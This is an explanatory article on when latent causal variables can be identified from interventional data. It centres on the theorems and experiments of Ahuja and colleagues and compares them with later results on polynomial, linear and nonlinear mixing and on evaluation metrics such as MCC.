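# Identifiability of latent causal variables from interventional data

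## Why observations alone do not determine the latent variables

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that infers, from raw measurements, the quantities that produced them. A photograph holds thousands of pixel values, but a few facts about the scene, such as where the objects are and how the light falls, may account for most of the differences between photographs. These facts are latent variables, which are unmeasured quantities that help produce the data. Latent variables are identifiable when unlimited data and the stated assumptions would together determine them uniquely.

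Observations alone are usually consistent with many different sets of latent variables. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proves that data from interventions on the latent variables can rule out some of these.

### Two balls in a box

Ahuja and colleagues use a picture of two balls in a box as their running example. The latent variables are the balls' coordinates, two for each ball, which form a vector z. A rendering program turns z into a picture x = g(z). In the image experiments, each picture has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, so z has four numbers and x has 12,288. The learner does not know g, the mixing function (which Ahuja and colleagues call the true decoder). They assume that two different arrangements of the balls never give the same picture; otherwise no method could tell the two arrangements apart.

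The position of Ball 1 influences the position of Ball 2. A structural causal model expresses this as a set of equations, one per variable, each of which computes a variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. With one coordinate per ball, a simple model is

V1 = U1, V2 = V1 + U2,

where V1 and V2 are the latent positions and U1 and U2 are independent noises. An intervention replaces one of these equations. A do intervention fixes the variable at a constant, for example V2 = 5. A perfect intervention is any intervention that cuts the variable off from its causes, so it covers do interventions as well as the case where someone places Ball 2 at random without regard to Ball 1. An imperfect intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes and may leave some dependence, as in V2 = 0.5·V1 + U2. Each dataset collected under one fixed condition, with or without an intervention,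 is an environment. The mixing function stays the same in all of them: the balls move differently, but the camera does not change.

The support of a variable, or group of variables, is the set of values it can take. If Ball 2 always lies within one unit of Ball 1, the support of (V1, V2) is a diagonal band. If every position of one ball can occur with every position of the other, the support is a full rectangle and the two variables have independent support. They can still be correlated, for example if Ball 2 can reach every part of the box but is usually near Ball 1.

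### Perfect reconstruction is not enough

A common way to learn a representation is to train two functions together. The encoder f maps a picture x to a short vector ẑ = f(x), and the decoder h maps that vector back to a picture. The goal of training is h(f(x)) = x for every picture in the data.

Suppose an autoencoder with encoder f and decoder h reconstructs every picture x perfectly. For any invertible map b on the short vectors, the encoder b∘f and decoder h∘b⁻¹ do so too, because h(b⁻¹(b(f(x)))) = h(f(x)) = x. If two of the original encoder's outputs were the heights of the two balls, the new encoder might instead return their sum and difference, or some complicated function of all four coordinates. Perfect reconstruction therefore shows that the representation has kept the information in the picture, but does not determine which variables carry it.

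### Adding independence

The simplest assumption about the distribution of the latent variables, that they are statistically independent, is not enough to identify them when they are Gaussian. Independence rules out every representation whose coordinates are dependent, but more than one representation with independent coordinates remains. Independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals, is based on the independence assumption.

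Let z1 and z2 be independent standard normal variables, that is, bell-shaped with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

w1 = (z1 − z2)/√2, w2 = (z1 + z2)/√2.

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so (w1, w2) has exactly the same distribution as (z1, z2). This is because the joint density, (1/2π)·exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2), depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation does not change. For example, the point (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.41), at the same distance. A decoder that first undoes the rotation will produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, even though moving z1 by one unit moves both w1 and w2 by about 0.71.

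Statisticians met this problem long ago in factor analysis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that if the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, they can be identified from a linear mixture, apart from their order and scale. When the mixture is nonlinear, independence and non-Gaussianity are not enough.

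*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. The pair's 1999 journal paper became the standard reference. The argument rests on a construction from the 1950s by Georges Darmois, which *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) describes. Given two observed variables x1 and x2, the construction replaces x1 with its percentile, the probability that the variable falls at or below its observed value. It then replaces x2 with its percentile among cases that share the same x1. This second percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x1, so the two results are independent. The construction works for any continuous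 distribution, but its first output is only x1 on a different scale. If independence were the only criterion, any raw measurement, such as a single microphone's signal, could therefore count as one of the hidden sources.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) made this point to deep learning researchers. It proved that for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. The proof extends the rotation above by converting each variable to its percentile, converting the percentile to a normal score, rotating, and converting back. For two variables uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes the normal scores (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91) after a 45-degree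 rotation, and finally (0.82, 0.82). The new variables are again uniform and independent.

The same team trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team could not pick out the good models without labels.

The two theorems rule out success only when no structure is assumed. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can use, so the task is not hopeless in practice. Some later work uses additional information about the data, such as the order of observations in time or a recorded label that changes the distribution of each latent variable. Other work restricts the mixing function. For instance, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires that small changes in different latent variables move the observation in perpendicular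 directions.

### A rival description made of noises

Causal variables pose an additional difficulty because they are usually dependent. In the two-ball model, V2 contains V1, so a method that requires independent coordinates will reject the true answer and may well accept a false one. Since V1 = U1 and V2 = U1 + U2, the mixing function g′(u1, u2) = g(u1, u1 + u2) produces exactly the same pictures from the noises (U1, U2) as g does from the positions (V1, V2).

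Both descriptions are easy to interpret. If the balls stand at 2 and 5, one description records the two positions and the other records the first position and the gap, 2 and 3. No collection of ordinary pictures gives a reason to prefer one over the other. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, call the second a "spurious ICA solution", whose causal graph has no arrows. They add that even a researcher who could observe the causal variables directly often could not determine the direction of every arrow from ordinary data. In this problem, the researcher has to recover the variables as well as the arrows.

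Interventions might distinguish the two descriptions because they act on the causal variables. Suppose someone fixes Ball 2 at 5 while Ball 1 continues to move. In the description by positions, one coordinate is constant. In the description by position and gap, neither coordinate is constant, because the gap equals 5 − V1 and changes whenever Ball 1 moves. A learner that requires one constant coordinate in this environment must therefore reject the description by position and gap. When the mixing function is a polynomial, do-interventions remove the ambiguity for the variables they fix, apart from shift and scale.

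Some interventions do not distinguish the two descriptions. Fixing Ball 1 at 2 holds one coordinate constant in both, since the gap keeps varying as before. The imperfect intervention that von Kügelgen and colleagues use as a warning also fails to distinguish them. It keeps the equation V2 = V1 + U2 and only widens the spread of U2, which the description by noises represents as a change in one independent variable.

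### Grades of identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. A simulated coin shows how this can fail. A computer draws a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads when the result is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the settings μ = 1, σ = 2 and μ = 3, σ = 6 both give heads about 69% of the time, and no number of tosses can distinguish them.

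That standard is too strict for latent variables. Nobody has observed them, so their order in the vector and their units are arbitrary. Researchers therefore ask for identifiability up to a transformation: every solution that fits the data and meets the constraints must equal the true latent variables up to a transformation of a stated kind. This transformation is the composite map f∘g from the true latent variables to the learned ones. The table lists kinds of identifiability roughly from weak to strong, using the example of Ball 1 at (p, q) and Ball 2 at (r, s).

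| What may still differ | A learned representation that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Any invertible map | (p + r³, q, r, s) |
| Affine map: invertible linear mixing plus a shift | (p + q, q + r, r + s, s + 4) |
| Block: mixing only within groups | (p + q³, q, r + s, r − s) |
| Reordering, with a separate invertible function per variable | (r³, eᵖ, s, q³) |
| Reordering, with shift and scale | (2r + 1, −p, 3s, q − 4) |

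In the middle of this ranking, neither the affine nor the block grade is strictly stronger than the other. An affine solution keeps straight lines straight but can mix all the variables together, while a block solution can bend the variables but keeps those of the two balls separate. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes block-level recovery as weaker than variable-by-variable recovery but often more realistic. The last grade, the strongest in the table, leaves undetermined only the order of the variables and each one's scale and offset, which are what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

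### How experiments measure recovery

Experimenters who know the true latent variables, usually because they simulated the data, compare them with the learned ones. The usual score for variable-by-variable recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable deep models, describes computing it by correlating every true variable with every learned one, finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, and averaging the matched correlations. If absolute correlations are used, the score lies between 0 and 1, and reordering, shifting or rescaling the learned variables does not change it.

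The other common score is R², the share of the variance in the true variables that a regression on the learned ones can predict. In the rotation example, a linear regression recovers z1 exactly as (w1 + w2)/√2 and z2 as (w2 − w1)/√2, so R² = 1. But the absolute correlation between each w and each z is only 0.71, so the MCC is 0.71. R² is 1 for any invertible linear mixture, so a high R² from linear regression is evidence that the variables were recovered up to an affine map, but not that each one was recovered separately. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) also allows a nonlinear regression. A high R² is then even weaker evidence, because a flexible enough regression can undo almost any invertible map.

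MCC can also be misleading. If a learned variable is the cube of a standard normal latent variable, recovery is perfect up to a separate invertible function, but the ordinary correlation is only 0.77. Correlating ranks instead of values fixes this. Scores that are too high are more worrying for causal work, where the latent variables are usually correlated. For example, an encoder that outputs the mixture (2z1 + z2, z1 + 2z2) has an MCC of 0.89 when the latent variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect and shows that MCC can approach 1 for entangled encoders when the correlation is strong. It also reports an MCC of 0.83 for pure random noise when the representation had half as many coordinates as there were samples. It is therefore sensible to report a random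 encoder's score alongside that of the trained encoder.

The true values of the latent variables are usually unknown for real photographs, so *ICE-BeeM* computes the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between two representations trained from different random starting points. A high MCC means that training reaches much the same representation each time, but that representation could still be a mixture of the variables that produced the photographs.

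## How interventions reveal latent variables in Ahuja et al.

Ahuja and colleagues first assume that the mixing function is a polynomial, which lets them recover the latent variables up to an affine map. They then use interventions to undo the linear mixing that remains.

### Step one: reconstruction with a polynomial decoder

Theorem 1 assumes that the mixing function g is a polynomial of finite degree p. Each observed dimension is then a weighted sum of terms such as 1, z1, z1² and z1·z2. The weights form a matrix G, with one row per observed dimension and one column per term. G must have full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. This guarantees that different latent vectors give different observations. The latent variables must also fill some region of their space, however small, not just a curve or surface.

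The learned decoder must be a polynomial of the same degree, but the encoder can be almost any function. Under these conditions, every encoder and decoder that reconstruct the data perfectly give ẑ = Az + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector.

The case of one latent variable and degree two shows why. Perfect reconstruction means that h(ẑ) = g(z), or

H·(1, ẑ, ẑ²) = G·(1, z, z²),

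where H holds the decoder's weights. Because G has full column rank, these equations can be solved for z and z² separately, and both solutions are polynomials in ẑ of degree at most two. Suppose the solution for z contained a ẑ² term. Its square would then contain a ẑ⁴ term, which contradicts the limit of degree two for z². So z is a linear function of ẑ, and ẑ is just z with a different scale and offset. The proof for more variables and higher degrees compares the highest powers in the same way.

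The limit on the decoder's degree is essential. If ẑ were the cube root of z, the decoder would need ẑ³ to produce z and ẑ⁶ to produce z², which is possible with degree six but not with degree two. When the degree is unknown, Ahuja and colleagues suggest starting too high and lowering it until perfect reconstruction becomes possible, while also requiring the decoder's own weight matrix to have full column rank.

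Theorem 1 needs no interventions, and it allows the latent variables to depend on each other in any way.

### Step two: a coordinate that must stay constant

Suppose the first step returned a = z1 + z2 and b = z1 − z2, and an experimenter then sets z2 = 2 while z1 varies. When z1 is 0, 1 and 3, a is 2, 3 and 5, and b is −2, −1 and 1. Both a and b change with z1, but a − b = 2z2 is always 4.

The learner searches for a weighted sum αa + βb that stays constant in this environment. The sum equals

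(α + β)·z1 + 2(α − β),

which changes with z1 unless β = −α. Only multiples of a − b qualify. Since a − b = 2·z2 in all the data, and not only under the intervention, the learner has recovered z2 apart from its scale. It did not need to know that the experimenter chose the value 2, or which latent variable the experimenter fixed.

This fails if z1 does not vary. With z1 fixed at 3, a is always 5 and b is always 1, so every weighted sum is constant and the mixture a would pass the test. Theorem 2 therefore requires the other variables to fill a region of their own space during the intervention. It is not enough for each of them to vary, because if a third variable z3 always equalled z1 during the intervention, then z2 + z1 − z3 would also stay constant.

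When these conditions hold, any learned coordinate that is constant on the do-intervention data equals the intervened variable up to shift and scale. One do intervention on each latent variable therefore recovers all of them up to order, shift and scale. The follow-up *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang, 2023) calls it over-simplifying to assume that each dataset comes from a different perfect intervention on a single variable.

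The argument does not depend on why z2 was constant. Ahuja and colleagues point out that Theorem 2 also covers systems with feedback loops and data that an analyst creates by selection, for example by keeping only the images with a certain background colour. Causation is not strictly needed, because the proof uses only the shape of the support. The procedure therefore recovers whichever linear combination was held fixed, whether it is a natural variable or an artificial one. If the analyst kept only the cases where z1 + z2 = 2, it would return z1 + z2.

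The theorem gives the positions of the two balls but does not recover the causal graph, so finding out which ball influences the other takes a separate analysis.

### Interventions that leave the variable random

Only do interventions hold the variable constant. For all other interventions, perfect or imperfect, Ahuja and colleagues use independent support, a condition from *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021). Wang and Jordan proved that variables with no causal arrows between them have independent support even when they share a hidden cause, as long as the hidden cause never makes any of their values impossible.

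Suppose z1 and z2 each range from −1 to 1 and every combination is possible, so their support is a square. The support of a = z1 + z2 and b = z1 − z2 is then a diamond. When a = 2, both latent variables must equal 1, so b must be 0. When a = 0, b can be anything from −2 to 2. A learner that requires independent support will reject a and b.

The general proof uses the extreme values of the learned coordinates. Suppose two of them both increase with z1. The first can be near its minimum only when z1 is near its minimum, and the second can be near its maximum only when z1 is near its maximum. Both can't happen at once, even though each can happen separately, so the two coordinates do not have independent support.

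Theorem 4 covers observational data. If every pair of latent variables has independent support, and every pair of learned coordinates is required to have it too, the latent variables can be recovered up to order, shift and scale. They can be correlated, unlike in classical linear ICA, but each must have a bounded range and take values right up to both ends. Normal variables don't meet these conditions because the support of a pair is the whole plane, as is the support of any invertible linear mixture of them.

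Theorem 3 applies the same idea to interventions that make the support of the intervened variable independent of its ancestors, which include all perfect interventions. It gives block recovery. If the support of one learned coordinate must be independent of the support of m others, that coordinate can depend on at most d − m of the d latent variables, and the m others cannot depend on any of these. If m = d − 1, the coordinate depends on only one latent variable.

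An imperfect intervention that weakens one latent variable's influence on another does not always make their supports independent. For example, under the intervention V2 = 0.5·V1 + U2, with V1 and U2 both between −1 and 1, V2 ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 when V1 = 1 and from −1.5 to 0.5 when V1 = −1. The range of V2 still depends on V1, so Theorem 3 does not apply.

The proof also has a gap. Both theorems assume independent support only for pairs of variables, but the proof relies on all the variables being able to be near the ends of their ranges at once, which can fail with three variables. One example is the solid with corners at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and the negatives of these four points. Viewed along any axis, its outline is a full square, so every pair of variables has independent support. Rotating the solid by 60 degrees about the line through (1, 1, 1) and (−1,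 −1, −1) leaves it unchanged, but turns the first variable into (2z1 − z2 + 2z3)/3. The new variables also satisfy the pairwise condition, although each mixes all three old ones. This is a counterexample to Theorem 4 as stated. The proof works if the support is a full box, meaning that every combination of the variables' values can occur. Under its own restriction on the mixing function, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* reaches the related conclusion that knowing the support determines the latent variables only up to the support's rigid symmetries.

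### Independent support as a training signal

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, turned the condition into a training penalty. Their example is animal photographs, in which cows usually stand on grass but can stand on sand. For each pair of learned coordinates, they take every combination of the observed values and measure the distance from the most isolated combination to its nearest data point. If the data were only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) would be missing, each at distance 1, and the penalty would be 1. They use pairs because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many variables.

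They trained more than 20,000 models. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered images with six known factors, adding the penalty to β-VAE, a standard method, raised the median disentanglement score from 0.71 to 0.91 when the factors were uncorrelated. When one factor was correlated with all the others, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.64. On MPI3D, a harder benchmark, the score with uncorrelated factors rose only from 0.26 to 0.33.

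Even when independent support is enough in theory to identify the latent variables, training may not find them. Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, tested the penalty on two correlated, linearly mixed variables with independent support, and recovered them only up to a rotation. The learned variables did not have independent support, so the failure came from the optimisation rather than the condition.

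The condition is also hard to check locally because it concerns how distant edges of the data line up. Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) instead looked for sharp jumps in the density of the data in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*. On images of two balls whose positions met the assumptions of both approaches, their method reached an MCC of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for training on independent support.

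### When the mixing function is not a polynomial

Without the polynomial assumption, a single do intervention per variable is not enough. Suppose the experimenter sets z2 = 2, and the learned variables are

ẑ1 = z1, ẑ2 = 2 + (z2 − 2)·exp(z1).

This map is smooth and invertible, so a suitable decoder can still reconstruct every observation. In the intervention data ẑ2 is always 2, as required, but elsewhere it depends on z1. For example, when z2 = 3, ẑ2 = 2 + exp(z1). The intervention constrains the representation only where z2 = 2. Ahuja and colleagues make the same point with a map that leaves the intervention data unchanged and distorts the rest. In the polynomial case that constraint was enough, because an affine function that does not depend on z1 when z2 = 2 does not depend on z1 at all.

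A second intervention at z2 = 3 would rule out this map, but not one that distorts only the values away from 2 and 3. Theorem 7 therefore uses interventions at many values. At each of them, the slope of the learned coordinate with respect to the other variables is zero. If slopes change at a rate of at most L, the slope at distance r from the nearest intervention value is at most L·r. With enough values spread over the variable's range, the learned coordinate depends very little on the other variables anywhere. The theorem also requires the other variables to range as widely under each intervention as they do without it. Recovery is approximate, and only up to an invertible function of the variable rather than up to shift and scale.

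### Experiments with polynomial mixing

Ahuja and colleagues generated 200-dimensional data by applying random polynomials of degree two or three to 6 or 10 latent variables. They trained an autoencoder on 10,000 observational and 10,000 interventional examples. For each do intervention, which set one variable to 2, they fitted a linear regression from the learned representation to an arbitrary constant. They left out the intercept because an intercept alone can fit any constant, with a weight of zero on every coordinate.

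For the uniform variables and the causal models in the main experiment, MCC rose from 0.60–0.80 after the first step to 0.95–1.00 after the second. The table gives the final MCC for all five types of latent distribution. Each range covers the four combinations of variable count and degree.

| Latent variables | Independent support, no interventions | One do intervention per variable | One do intervention per variable, neural decoder |
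|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 0.91–0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Uniform, correlated | 0.85–0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.58–0.68 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.80–0.97 |
| Sparse causal model | 0.59–0.73 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.77–0.94 |
| Dense causal model | 0.60–0.70 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.82–0.92 |

Training on independent support worked for the uniform variables, including the correlated ones, but not for the Gaussian mixtures or the causal models. The theory predicts this, because the mixtures and the causal models' Gaussian noise are unbounded. In one setting with a dense causal model, the training lowered MCC from 0.75 to 0.62.

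The last column shows results with the polynomial decoder replaced by an ordinary neural network, which has no built-in information about the form or degree of the mixing function. Theorem 2 does not cover this case. Interventions still helped a great deal, but scores were usually lower for polynomials of degree three than for degree two.

One of the polynomial settings also falls outside the theorem. G can have full column rank only if there are at least as many observed dimensions as polynomial terms. A calculation from the paper's figures gives 28 terms for six variables at degree two, 84 for six at degree three, 66 for ten at degree two and 286 for ten at degree three. The last number exceeds the 200 observed dimensions used, yet MCC with do interventions was still 0.97–1.00 in that setting. Full column rank is sufficient for the proof but may not be necessary. Theorem 5 relaxes it for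 sparse polynomials, in which many terms have zero weight, but that does not explain this result because the experiment drew every weight from a normal distribution.

### Experiments with images

The image experiments use the two balls. Positions run from 0.1 to 0.9 in each direction. In the two causal models, the position of Ball 1 determines which quarter of the box Ball 2 appears in. The encoder outputs 25 numbers instead of four, because an autoencoder with four was hard to train. In the second step, a small neural network for each variable replaces the linear regression. The table shows how MCC changed with the number of values at which the interventions fixed each variable.

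| Values per variable | Independent positions | Linear causal model | Nonlinear causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The rise in scores from one value to five fits Theorem 7, but the low scores with one value may also have a simpler cause. The network in the second step only has to output a constant on the intervention data, which it can do by ignoring the picture. The theorem excludes this solution because it requires the whole representation to reconstruct the data, but the algorithm's second step does not enforce that requirement. With several values, the network has to output a different number for each, so it must use the picture.

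The choice of intervention values may partly explain why the scores level off. Ahuja and colleagues spaced them evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, while Theorem 7 assumes they cover the whole range. A ball at 0.1 is therefore at least 0.15 from the nearest intervention value, however many there are.

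## What later theorems require and what they recover

Ahuja and colleagues restrict the mixing function to polynomials and place almost no restrictions on the causal model. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, assume both the mixing function and the causal model are linear. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, allow any smooth invertible mixing function but require a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues restrict neither to a particular form, but for more than two variables they need twice as many interventions and must know which two datasets share a target. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, drop that last requirement.

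| Theorem | Mixing function | Latent causal model | Interventions | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per variable | Graph; variables up to order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any | One do intervention per variable | Variables up to order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per variable, not do | Graph; variables up to order and scale |
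| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Smooth, invertible | Any with positive density | One perfect stochastic per variable | Graph; variables up to order and an invertible function of each |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Smooth, invertible | Any with positive density | Two perfect stochastic per variable, in known pairs | The same |
| Varici and colleagues, general mixing | Smooth, invertible | Any with positive density | Two perfect stochastic per variable, pairs unknown | The same |

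None of these theorems requires the learner to know which variable an experimenter changed.

### A linear Gaussian causal model

The proof by Buchholz and colleagues compares how common a picture is in an interventional dataset and in the observational one. Take the two-ball model V2 = V1 + U2 with standard normal noises, and suppose an experimenter draws the position of Ball 2 from a standard normal distribution without regard to Ball 1. The logarithm of the density ratio is then

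(V2 − V1)²/2 − V2²/2.

With Gaussian variables, a perfect intervention gives at most two squared terms of this kind, plus a linear term if it shifts the mean. If the variable has no causes, there is only one squared term. The mixing function preserves this pattern because it changes both densities by the same factor. Starting from the variables without causes, the proof uses the pattern to recover the latent variables up to an invertible linear map. The theorem of Squires and colleagues for linear mixing then completes the proof.

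A do intervention confines the data to a slice of the latent space, so the interventional distribution has no density to put in the ratio. Buchholz and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that, when the mixing is nonlinear, do interventions fail to determine the variables even up to a linear map. Ahuja and colleagues can use do interventions because their polynomial assumption has already removed the nonlinearity.

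The same ratio can be used to train a model. A neural network learns to tell observational from interventional samples, and its last layer has the form of the log ratio. With ten latent variables and 100 observed dimensions, the method reached an MCC of 0.98, against 0.62 for a variational autoencoder, a standard model trained without information about the interventions. On pictures of five balls, the scores were 0.94 and 0.31. The interventions in these experiments shifted the mean of the target. In a test without shifts, on linearly mixed data, the nonlinear version of the method scored 0.05, although the theorem covers that case. Buchholz and colleagues attribute the low score to the shape of the training loss, which makes the best solution hard to find.

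### No fixed form for either part

Without the Gaussian assumption the log ratio can have any shape, but it can still show which variable changed. Suppose two datasets both come from perfect interventions on Ball 2. In the first, the experimenter draws its position from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and in the second from one with mean 1 and variance 1. Ball 1 moves as usual in both. The joint density of the positions is the density of V1 times the new density of V2. Dividing the second joint density by the first cancels the part for V1 and leaves

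r(V2) = exp(V2 − 1/2).

Nobody observes V2, but the pictures determine the ratio, because the mixing function's effect on the density also cancels. A picture with Ball 2 at 2 is about 4.5 times as common in the second dataset as in the first, wherever Ball 1 is.

The learner has to describe the two datasets in the same way, as two interventions on one of its own coordinates, say ẑ2. In its description the ratio is therefore some function r̂ of ẑ2 alone. Both descriptions apply to the same pictures, so

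r̂(ẑ2) = r(V2).

If ẑ1 varies while ẑ2 stays fixed, the left side does not change, so r(V2) does not change. Since r is strictly increasing, V2 cannot change either, so it is a function of ẑ2 alone. The description by position and gap fails this test, because exp(V1 + gap − 1/2) depends on both V1 and the gap.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues apply this argument to each variable in turn. They assume that the slope of the ratio is never zero, because if the densities for two variables were flat over the same region in every dataset, a learner could mix the two variables within that region without changing any of the data. Once the variables are separated, the graph follows from the independences among them, provided that influences along different causal paths never cancel exactly.

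The paired theorem needs 2d interventional datasets for d variables and no observational one. With only one intervention per variable, each interventional dataset must be compared with observational data, and the ratio for Ball 2 becomes exp(V1²/2 − V1·V2), which depends on both balls. The two-variable theorem therefore recovers Ball 1 first. Ball 1 has no causes, so its ratio depends on V1 alone and the argument above applies. The theorem then uses the dataset in which the experimenter places Ball 2 at random, where both V2 and ẑ2 are independent of Ball 1. For every position of Ball 1, the map from ẑ2 to V2 must therefore turn the same distribution of ẑ2 into the same distribution of V2. An increasing map can do this only by matching percentiles, and a decreasing one only by matching them in reverse, so the map is the same for every position of Ball 1.

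The learner could still attribute each interventional dataset to the wrong variable. Suppose it keeps ẑ1 as the cause of ẑ2 but treats the intervention on Ball 2 as one on ẑ1, and the intervention on Ball 1 as one on ẑ2. Under this assignment, the ratio exp(V1²/2 − V1·V2) depends only on ẑ1, which the intervention on Ball 1 does not affect. The ratio should then have the same distribution in the observational data as in the data where the experimenter moved Ball 1. But if the experimenter shifted the mean of V1 from 0 to 3, the average logarithm of the ratio falls from −0.5 to −5, which rules out the swap. The theorem's genericity condition is that the distribution of this ratio differs between the two datasets. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that this condition fails only if the original and new distributions are finely tuned to each other.

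They conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable is enough for any number of variables, under similar conditions. The difficulty is the number of wrong attributions, which rises from 5 for three variables to more than 3.6 million for ten. In their test with three variables and one intervention on each, the correct attribution usually fitted the data best. Liang, Kekić and colleagues proved in *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) that one perfect intervention per variable, together with observational data, is enough for any number of variables when the learner knows the graph and the targets. In 2024, the multi-node paper by Varici and colleagues still cited two interventions per variable as the established result when the learner knows neither.

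All these results recover each variable only up to an unknown invertible function, and von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further interventional data could remove this ambiguity. A learner therefore cannot predict exactly where a ball will land after an intervention, but it can recover how strongly one variable influences another if the measure of strength compares distributions and does not depend on units.

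These theorems and those of Ahuja and colleagues each cover cases the other does not. The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues require densities that are positive everywhere, whereas the independent-support theorems require bounded ranges. This difference is narrowed in an appendix, according to which positivity on a box, where each variable has its own interval, would also suffice. But if Ball 2 always stays within one unit of Ball 1, the support is a diagonal band and the density-ratio theorems do not apply. The do-intervention theorem can still handle that case if the mixing function is a polynomial, but it does not cover non-polynomial mixing, which the density-ratio theorems allow.

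### Imperfect and missing interventions

Suppose an intervention on Ball 2 only halves the influence of Ball 1, so that V2 = V1 + U2 becomes V2 = 0.5·V1 + U2. A learner could use the coordinates V1 and ẑ2 = V2 − 0.25·V1 instead of the true positions. Then ẑ2 = 0.75·V1 + U2 without the intervention and ẑ2 = 0.25·V1 + U2 with it. The change in ẑ2 is also an imperfect intervention on one variable, and these coordinates fit the data as well as the true positions do.

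Subtracting 0.5·V1 instead gives ẑ2 = 0.5·V1 + U2 before the intervention and ẑ2 = U2 after it, which looks like a perfect intervention. A researcher who wrongly assumed a perfect intervention would recover V2 − 0.5·V1 rather than V2, and could not detect the error from the quality of the fit.

Buchholz and colleagues show that imperfect interventions in their setting determine only which variables are ancestors of which. If the interventions change only the noise, they don't determine even that, because every graph is compatible with the data. For unrestricted models with a known graph, Liang and colleagues show that each learned variable can still depend on the true variable and all its ancestors. In the chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, the third learned variable may mix all three. Six sufficiently varied imperfect interventions on Z3 rule out Z1, but the learned variable may still mix Z2 and Z3.

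Leaving one variable untouched causes the same problem. If experimenters move only Ball 1, the gap V2 − V1 is still as acceptable a coordinate as V2. Liang and colleagues prove that perfect interventions on d − 1 of the d variables are too few whenever the remaining variable has a cause, even if the learner knows the graph. If the variables have no causal links, d − 1 interventions are enough, because the last variable must be independent of all the others. With d − 2 interventions, two variables remain untouched, and a learner can mix them as in ordinary nonlinear ICA.

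### Changing several variables at once

The requirement of one intervention per variable applies to experiments that change a single variable at a time. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, study experiments that change an unknown group of variables. They assume that mixing is linear and that an intervention changes a given variable in the same way each time. The log density ratio for a group is then the sum of the log ratios for its members. Suppose three datasets come from interventions on variables 1 and 2, on 1 and 3, and on 2 and 3. Adding the first two log ratios and subtracting the third leaves twice the log ratio for variable 1.

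This works if d of the groups are linearly independent when each is written as a row of zeros and ones. With perfect interventions and additive noise, the theorem recovers every variable up to order and scale. In simulations with ten observed dimensions and 100,000 samples per environment, MCC was 0.98 for four variables and 0.87 for eight. The estimated graphs were much less accurate. With eight variables, they had an average of 9.7 wrong edges, while the true graphs had an average of 14 edges.

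That design still needs d interventional datasets, but a well-chosen set of groups can require far fewer. For example, eight variables can each be given a different three-digit binary label. For each digit, one experiment intervenes on the variables whose digit is 0 and another on those whose digit is 1. Any two variables differ in some digit, so for each of them, some experiment changes it and not the other. Sets of groups with this property are called strongly separating. The labeling scheme uses six experiments for eight variables and 20 for 1,000.

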